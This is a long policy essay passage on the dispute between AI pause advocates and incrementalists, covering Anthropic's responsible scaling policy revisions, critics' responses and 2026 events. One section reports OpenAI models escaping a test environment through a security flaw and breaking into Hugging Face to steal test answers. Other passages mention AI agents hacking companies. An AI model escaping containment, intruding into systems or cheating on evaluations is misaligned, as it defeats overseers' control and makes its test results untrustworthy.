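Twenty days after the freeze vote, the House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, by 239 votes to 186 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*, 1983). The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members must have voted for both the freeze on new missiles and the MX. In December 1982, the House had refused to fund building the MX, in what The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called the first vote in memory by either chamber against a nuclear weapon. Because the freeze resolution was non-binding, members could support it to please voters and still fund the missile. Meyer (1993) sees this as typical of American institutions, which give dissenters many easy ways to take part and so tend to divide and absorb their movements.

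Reagan also took over some of the movement's language. From April 1982 he said repeatedly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1984 he ran for re-election as a supporter of arms control and won easily. He never negotiated a freeze, but in his second term he agreed on large arms reductions with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. By the early 1990s both countries had cut their arsenals and stopped testing.

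Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, calls this an important victory for the campaign. Reagan's advisers admitted they had feared the freeze, and in 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Cortright, reviewing a history of the campaign by Henry Maar, agrees that it pushed the administration towards negotiation, though he says the House resolution itself did nothing to restrain the buildup. The main difficulty for this view is that the agreements came after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the campaign was already losing momentum. Wittner answers that Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement and took much of their advice. When he presented his argument at the Wilson Center, another historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted it but disagreed with him on important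 points.

Meyer writes that the outcome was "both less and more" than most activists had imagined. The arms controllers in the coalition got treaties and deeper cuts than a freeze would have required, while those who wanted production to stop for good got less than they had hoped for. An essay published by the Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan's embrace of disarmament weakened the movement and that people lost sight of the original goal. It suggests that a worldwide freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons.

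One part of the freeze did become law. After a national conference in 1985, the campaign and its allies stopped asking Congress to endorse a complete freeze and instead asked it to withhold money for particular activities. Both chambers voted to cut off funds for nuclear tests after several years of lobbying.

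## What do pause advocates and incrementalists disagree about?

Pause advocates and incrementalists both think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but since 2023 they have argued in public over whether to ask for a halt or for safeguards. Unlike the radical pacifists and arms controllers in the nuclear freeze campaign, they have not united behind a single demand. At least one leading incrementalist has written that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, so the disagreement is largely about how companies and governments will behave.

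### The open letter and PauseAI

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory stopped. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of AI for about two decades, wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little and that governments should shut down large training runs everywhere, indefinitely. In May a Dutch software entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma, founded PauseAI, which organises protests and lobbies for an international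 treaty.

Developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet inspect a much more capable one and show that it is safe. Pause advocates would therefore put the burden of proof on developers. They argue that a company should not build its next system unless it can satisfy an outside authority that the system is safe. If no company can do so, they want all of them to halt until one can. Defenders of the open letter add that the companies should not decide when to resume, because the commercial pressure that made them race would also encourage them to pause late and resume early.

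### How a responsible scaling policy works

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had developed the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

An RSP consists of if-then commitments. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It also names the safeguards such a model would need against misuse and theft of the weights. It then tests its models for the capability. When a model has it, or the tests can no longer rule this out, the developer must put the safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what models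 several generations away would need.

The original policy also committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models, or to delay releasing them, if the safeguards were not ready in time, until it could comply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, traces the history of an exception to this commitment. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. In that case Anthropic would press the US government to act.

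The policy had its main practical test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models would not help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for this purpose without something very much like the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal made it harder for them to refuse. He is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

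The policy was less useful for determining whether the danger had arrived. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, made the best-known argument for asking for RSPs instead of a pause. He argued that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign for companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs. A company or a minister who hears a demand to "pause" does not know what to do next, but an RSP is a specific document they can adopt. Its strictest terms apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

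Hubinger also thought that early successes would make later ones easier. Once most companies had made such commitments, governments could force the rest to follow, a kind of problem he thought governments solve well. Eventually a company whose model might be able to seize control from people would have to show that it understood the model's inner workings, or stop scaling up. So the pause in his title depended on the law. A reader commented in early 2025 that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, though government-enforced RSPs, preferably international ones, might be. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been the second step of his plan.

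That October, Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company called Conjecture, and a co-author who gave only his first name, Gabe, published an essay accusing much of the AI safety community of lying. They wrote that many colleagues privately believed all progress towards artificial general intelligence would stop in a saner world, but were much louder in their support for RSPs. They argued that this gave politicians a false idea of what the field thought, even if every public statement was literally true. When the two men argued for a stop, people told them that they were in the minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

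The two were objecting to what researchers on social movements call a contrast effect, which made the incrementalists look reasonable at their expense. One reader suggested that they were providing a radical flank, which might be useful. Another defended the incrementalists' honesty, arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20.

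Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready*, published that autumn, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, and called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) a compromise with people who thought the risks remote or manageable. He argued that these people would never support an immediate halt but might agree that certain discoveries would justify one. He also said that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should end up stricter than companies' own rules.

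This answers the charge of dishonesty in Karnofsky's own case, but RSPs could still do the damage that Leahy and Gabe described, because a company arguing against a moratorium could cite a sincere endorsement of RSPs as easily as an insincere one.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it. He joined the staff in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

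| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels that Anthropic undertook to reach itself | A short list of commitments, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
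| Protection of weights from state-backed hackers | Expected at higher levels | An industry recommendation |
| Safety goals | Part of the required levels | A public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | A "Risk Report" every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Version 3.0 kept the existing ASL-3 protections. It also required outside experts to review a Risk Report if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed material needed to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

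The two remaining grounds for delay are narrow. One requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the other requires all its close rivals to have strong safeguards. Neither applies if a single careless rival is close behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a lone pause in that situation could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

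Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards were also not yet achievable. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

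Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop, which would hurt it badly and, in his view, bring little public benefit. He does not think their judgements were unreasonable, but he felt great pressure to find that the models were below the thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

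Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then, and the version in force in early December 2026 is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, ask for outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also published the new reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out a chain of numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and discusses the limits of the argument.

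### What the critics answered

Few critics thought that Anthropic should have paused merely to keep its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, called the old policy unworkable and said the company was right to abandon it, but thought it should answer for breaking a promise. He recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him and reproduces a 2023 exchange in which Hubinger rebuked someone for doubting that the policy specified when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy was clear about the conditions for pausing, not that those conditions would never change.

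Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, points out that the change went further than the old exception. Anthropic had said it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold first, and now it was prepared to be the first to cross. He gives the company credit for admitting this before it had to, but concludes that its published plans are statements of intent and that it should stop calling them commitments.

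Some Anthropic staff agreed with part of this. Drake Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, said he and other employees had shown poor judgement in making the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were.

Other critics questioned the claim that Anthropic had no choice. Anthropic treats the lack of political will as outside its control, but a reader of Karnofsky's essay replied that the head of a leading AI company can change it. The reader argued that more politicians would consider a pause if Amodei said publicly that one was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but eventually decided that being honest was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had already thought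 Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Amodei has since moved some way towards the critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for laws that would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Amodei still describes stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

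### Company staff, evaluators and legislators

Incrementalists work in very different positions, so an objection to one group may not apply to another. Staff at AI companies can change how their employer builds and releases models. For example, people inside Anthropic built Karnofsky's classifiers. But employees depend on the company for income and influence, and the company can rewrite its policy when the policy becomes inconvenient.

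Outside evaluators such as METR can publish bad news a company would rather keep quiet, but they cannot stop a release. They had hoped that a failed test would trigger a company's commitment to pause. Mowshowitz argues that the loss of that commitment undermines their strategy, because a company that fails a test can now rely on its own judgement. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too gradually to set off an alarm. He took the change as more evidence that society was unprepared.

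Unlike staff or evaluators, legislators can bind every company at once, but so far they have mainly required disclosure. Williams and Freund find that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic says these laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Karnofsky writes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

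### Radicals and moderates

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. In 2025 he described the split as one between "radicals", who want costly restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" like himself, who look for measures that companies might adopt on a small safety budget. He said he did not necessarily disagree with the radicals and was excited about many of their projects, but he argued that moderates work under conditions better for thinking clearly.

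Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the technology well and notice weak arguments. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and give their arguments less attention. Radicals can therefore go months without anyone catching a mistake, and they learn to look for what grabs an audience. Shlegeris thought many radicals had become careless as a result. He added that this did not show the moderates had the right strategy, and that working inside an AI company carried serious risks to a person's judgement.

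Yudkowsky replied that people become moderates by believing things that sound reasonable, but the truth may not sound reasonable. In his view, anyone who follows the evidence to an alarming conclusion will therefore look like an extremist. He cited a forecast from Open Philanthropy that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. Others pointed out that he had misdated the forecast and misquoted the report. Even so, the forecast has aged badly, and moderates had taken it seriously.

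Shlegeris was mostly defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs. Someone who expects disaster can still decide that the most useful thing to do is get a company to install better monitoring. But the choice of strategy can influence belief. Several people observed that it is harder to think badly of a company after making friends there, and that its staff correct an outsider only where they think the outsider is wrong. Another compared the moderates to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Expert feedback makes a person more accurate about the questions the experts discuss, which may not be the ones that matter most.

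Both men offered only anecdotes. A fair test would compare predictions that people in each camp recorded in advance, and include the radicals' failures as well as the moderates'.

### How likely is catastrophe, and do small improvements help?

The two camps' estimates of the risk overlap more than their slogans suggest. Leahy and Gabe based their demand for an immediate stop on a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Around the same time, Karnofsky estimated that if companies carried on as they were, there was a 10 to 90 per cent chance of a world run by AI with goals its makers did not intend, or something similar. Some incrementalists are more hopeful. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

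Pause advocates and incrementalists disagree more deeply about how much modest safeguards reduce risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 30 per cent and that a few safeguards that are easy to adopt would cut it to 25. Anyone who accepts those numbers should want the safeguards, and Karnofsky thinks about risk in roughly this way. He contrasts his view with the view that disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safety measures than any of them now plans. On that view, the risk might be 95 per cent and the same safeguards might cut it only to 94.9, so the effort would be better spent on gaining time.

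### Can anyone make rivals stop?

Anthropic describes the race as a collective action problem, like the one copyleft solved for the two software firms by binding both. If AI companies were in the same position, a law that stopped all of them would suit each one.

Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If they would rather race than have everyone stop, no voluntary agreement will hold and someone will have to force them to stop, which is what pause advocates are asking for. The argument against a lone pause defeats the commitment in the old RSP, but it doesn't apply to a treaty. According to Semafor, even the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down on its own without regulators.

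The incrementalists' better argument is that a campaign for a full pause may produce a bad partial one. Karnofsky warned in 2023 that a ban might cover large training runs but not chips or better algorithms, which would let developers make a sudden leap when the ban ended. Researchers might also move to countries without a ban, or careful companies might obey it while careless ones found loopholes. Even so, he thought an American law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other countries had agreed to it. He opposed a poorly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel.

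Amodei objects to a pause even as a goal. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up AI's benefits to medicine and the poor. A pause advocate who accepted the point about authoritarian states would have to show that a treaty could bind China and that each side could check the other's compliance.

People also disagree about what the public would accept. A reader of Karnofsky's 2023 essay cited surveys showing considerable support for a pause and thought that moral disapproval could shut the industry down even without regulation. Another replied that a pause of more than ten years would also have to stop advances in chips, which would in effect dismantle Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. This second reader doubted that voters would support that once they saw the losses in jobs and share prices.

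### Do companies keep their promises?

The sceptics made the better prediction about the commitment that mattered most to pause advocates. Yudkowsky had never trusted Anthropic's RSP, and the company withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had led to a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people had earlier come away from conversations with Anthropic employees believing the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did.

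The rest of the company's record is better. It activated ASL-3 when its policy called for it, although in the same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. A review of the first year found small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. Companies seem to keep promises that take effort more reliably than promises that would make them fall behind competitors. Incrementalists can use promises that take effort, and version 3.0 sets goals that are meant to be hard but achievable. A company that kept a promise to pause would fall behind, so pause advocates have good reason to want a law.

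### Do partial measures buy time or legitimacy?

Hubinger expected RSPs to lead to laws that would eventually force companies to stop, while Leahy and Gabe expected RSPs to make continued scaling look responsible. Both predictions were partly right. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Governments then wrote laws based on the practice, as Hubinger had hoped, but did not include a requirement to pause.

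Karnofsky argues that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them does, so he wants companies to adopt more safety measures that do not slow them down. That could make the law steadily stricter about testing, security and disclosure. It is unlikely to produce a halt, because he does not believe any leading company will pause or slow down much on its own because of a safety policy.

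Pause advocates fear that lawmakers who pass a transparency law will feel they have dealt with the problem. Stallman had the same kind of worry, that open source would displace free software. In 2023 Karnofsky thought the danger was fairly small. He argued that politicians who wanted strict rules would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and that if politicians didn't want strict rules, a voluntary standard with a conditional pause would be better than nothing. The argument for a voluntary standard is weaker now that the company with the best-known conditional pause has mostly given it up.

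## Have pause advocates helped or hindered the incrementalists so far?

None of the leading AI companies stopped in response to the open letter, but three years later, in the summer of 2026, they endorsed preparations for slowing AI development. Pause advocates had kept the idea under discussion and probably helped a little. Events that year explain the timing better. AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and AI began to speed up its own development. The clearest sign of damage to the incrementalists is the public break in November between Anthropic and many of its former allies, but most of the complaints were about Anthropic's own decisions.

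### Two predictions

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that public campaigning would help moderates by widening the range of policies that others took seriously, which would be a positive radical flank effect. She expected even bland public advocacy to do this, because people worried about AI had mostly talked to companies and officials in private.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, agreed with the campaigners that AI should develop more slowly, and he thought campaigns for strong rules could do some good. But he feared that the movement would repeat the mistakes of environmentalism. Some environmentalists oppose nuclear power and carbon capture because they suspect that these remedies comfort people without addressing the underlying problem. Ngo thought AI safety campaigners might similarly turn against the most useful research on alignment, the work of making AI systems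 pursue the goals their developers intend.

Ngo's critics replied that environmentalists had also won laws and directed enormous sums into clean energy. Ngo granted that environmentalists had done well at raising money for renewables, but he doubted that money would speed up alignment research as much, partly because progress in alignment is harder to measure.

Elmore's prediction is about how outsiders treat moderates, while Ngo's is about how a movement treats its own researchers, so both could come true.

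### Tactics and money

PauseAI mostly holds marches and lobbies politicians. Its Australian branch, which depends on volunteers, shares sample emails to members of parliament and will send an experienced volunteer along to a newcomer's first meeting. One of the branch's founders estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI.

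A separate group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of its members for doing so. The group describes itself as nonviolent. In November 2025 it said that it had expelled a member who had assaulted another member and had renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police he might be a danger to AI developers.

Pause protests still draw small crowds. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones. In the experiments on animal rights and climate groups, disruptive tactics made a moderate group slightly more popular, but a radical demand had no significant effect. If that holds for AI, orderly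 marches for a pause have probably done little to make incrementalists look reasonable.

PauseAI was still appealing for money to hire staff in 2026. Other groups that warn about AI have far more money, and opponents have used this against all of them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes a wave of social media posts in September 2026 accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Some posts said the campaign aimed to promote left-wing politics, and others said it aimed to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston blames industry insiders and political groups for spreading the accusation, and says it won over several politicians and influenced the White House. He is an interested party because he runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, but he concedes that many well-funded groups do promote concern about AI.

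The posts treated AI companies and their critics as one group, which is how guilt by association would spread from one wing of a movement to another. But the backlash followed a resignation at Anthropic, not anything a pause group had done.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The letter said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

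The signers wanted the option of a pause, but their letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later gave the number of signers as 1,324.

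OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The table, from Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives an early count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
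| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96 per cent of these employees had not signed, so the letter doesn't show what most of the industry thinks. Mowshowitz observes that the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, a much larger share of whom signed.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models found an unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The breach very likely led more people to sign; Nolan writes that it appears to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies.

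The breach cannot explain everything, because Anthropic had already called in June for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. It was the first leading company to do so, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, and it disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Anthropic's stated reason, that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight, also doesn't depend on any influence from pause advocates.

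The best evidence for Elmore's prediction is how the signers described the letter. One OpenAI employee, who said he was not in favour of stopping, called it the first letter of its sort that he found "meaningfully reasonable". He was evidently comparing it with earlier, more radical appeals, which is consistent with a contrast effect. But he may simply have preferred a milder request, and would have signed it without the comparison.

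The wording also suggests that being associated with pause advocates had become awkward. Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many signatures partly because it used the word "pacing" instead of pause, slowdown or shutdown, and because it separated preparing to act from acting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape the language. Mowshowitz says many opponents ignored both distinctions anyway, and some treated the signers as allies of the campaign against data centres.

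Some of the letter's signers were determined to prevent a permanent stop, while others mostly agreed with PauseAI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive, and a colleague, Micah Carroll, wanted governments to be able to impose even an indefinite ban at short notice.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of a halt, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might make possible. He welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but he saw little use in "security measures" against AI that could improve itself. This is close to the attitude Ngo worried about, in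 which campaigners dismiss a remedy because it is only partial. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, answered that it was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the risk could sign it.

### The calls to slow down in September

On 3 September the main sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the AI companies to agree on a common pace. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) proposed a framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. They wanted it to last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems. They thought AI was likely to move faster than governments, but they did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation.

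Pause advocates had feared that legislators who passed a disclosure law would consider the problem dealt with. These five legislators had passed such laws and were now asking for more. But they are among those most committed to the subject, so others may well have lost interest.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote three days later that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had argued for responsible scaling policies in 2023 and now led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

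paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the resignation, reports that Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Altman had told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials. Neither chief executive was offering to stop alone.

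The Trump administration was not persuaded. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

The state legislators cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Pachocki and Hubinger cited the unsolved technical problem. These stated reasons are weak evidence of whether activists influenced them, since a company's chief scientist has little reason to credit protesters outside the office. But the most widely read warning of the year came from Coxon, an employee who had spent three years training these models and did not need a protest to learn what the companies were doing. He later spoke at the November demonstration, so in his case an insider gave the activists publicity.

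### OpenAI's halts

Altman said on a podcast that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Mowshowitz wrote about the employees' letter the day after it appeared, and Altman had already made that statement by then, so the letter can hardly have caused that first pause. Fortune (2026) reports that staff concerns were part of the reason both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Those concerns could have influenced how long the pauses lasted or what they covered.

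OpenAI halted work again from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Both times the company was responding to a specific failure of its own, so the breaches explain the halts much better than pressure from pause groups does.

The halts still give pause advocates an argument. OpenAI stopped its most important work for 11 days without waiting for its rivals, which shows that a leading company can stop on its own when it is frightened enough. But the halts do not show that a company could stay stopped for a year, or that it would stop before something went wrong.

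### The superintelligence bill and public opinion

The 2026 event that looks most like the pause advocates' work is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (November 2026), it would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The bill has not become law.

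Incrementalists had not been asking for such a ban, but pause advocates had wanted one for years. The Future of Life Institute publicly called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. So pause advocates probably supplied much of the idea, even if the summer's breaches persuaded the sponsors that it was time to act. In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. If Congress passes the narrower ban after refusing the broad one, that would be a good example of a radical demand making a smaller one easier to accept.

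American voters were worried about AI too. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite another poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November, though more said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. A political action committee that backs candidates who would regulate AI and data centres won all six races it spent money on.

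These figures put pressure on politicians, but much of the worry had little to do with extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests in July against data centres, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) links the midterm results to the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy. Pause groups could draw on that discontent, but there is no sign they created most of it.

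### The break with Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

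*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement's claim that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges does not fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length.

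The leaders of the pause movement signed, including Elmore, Soares, Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Connor Leahy, who now works for the campaign group ControlAI. So did opponents of a pause, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers included Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

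The names displayed at publication did not include Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter, or Karnofsky, Shlegeris or Coxon. Some may have declined, and others may never have been invited. No one on the list gave a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The coalition includes people who oppose any slowdown, so the statement is not simply an attack by pause advocates on incrementalists. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to Anthropic's safety branding and its pursuit of power, and people can share those objections whatever they think of a pause. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) had already described the wider argument as one among many competing factions.

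The statement does challenge one incrementalist strategy, keeping the most responsible developer in the lead. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute that month between supporters of this strategy and people who would rather persuade developers to stop advancing. Other incrementalists have less at stake, because outside evaluators and legislators can do their work whichever company leads.

Nolan reports that some prominent people in AI safety now see Anthropic as a threat instead of an ally. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was trying to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to its original vision. This general defence did not address the statement's charges.

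The quarrel has had no obvious effect on Anthropic's business. Its share offering raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared. The company's market value then fell from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion, but investors had been selling technology shares since early November because they feared fewer data centres would be built.

A loss of trust could matter more. Anthropic employs many alignment researchers, and its staff provided nearly half of the early signatures on the employees' letter. If people outside the company stop working with its researchers or believing their results, safety research will suffer much as Ngo feared. So far there have been angry statements but no reports of abandoned joint research.

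Pause advocates intensified this dispute, but most of their criticism rests on Anthropic's own conduct. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology in order to do it more safely than a rival must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic has not. He does not insist that building such technology on those grounds is always wrong. Anthropic would have been harder to criticize in this way if it had kept its conditional promise to pause or pressed harder for strict laws.

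### How far the events of 2026 can establish cause

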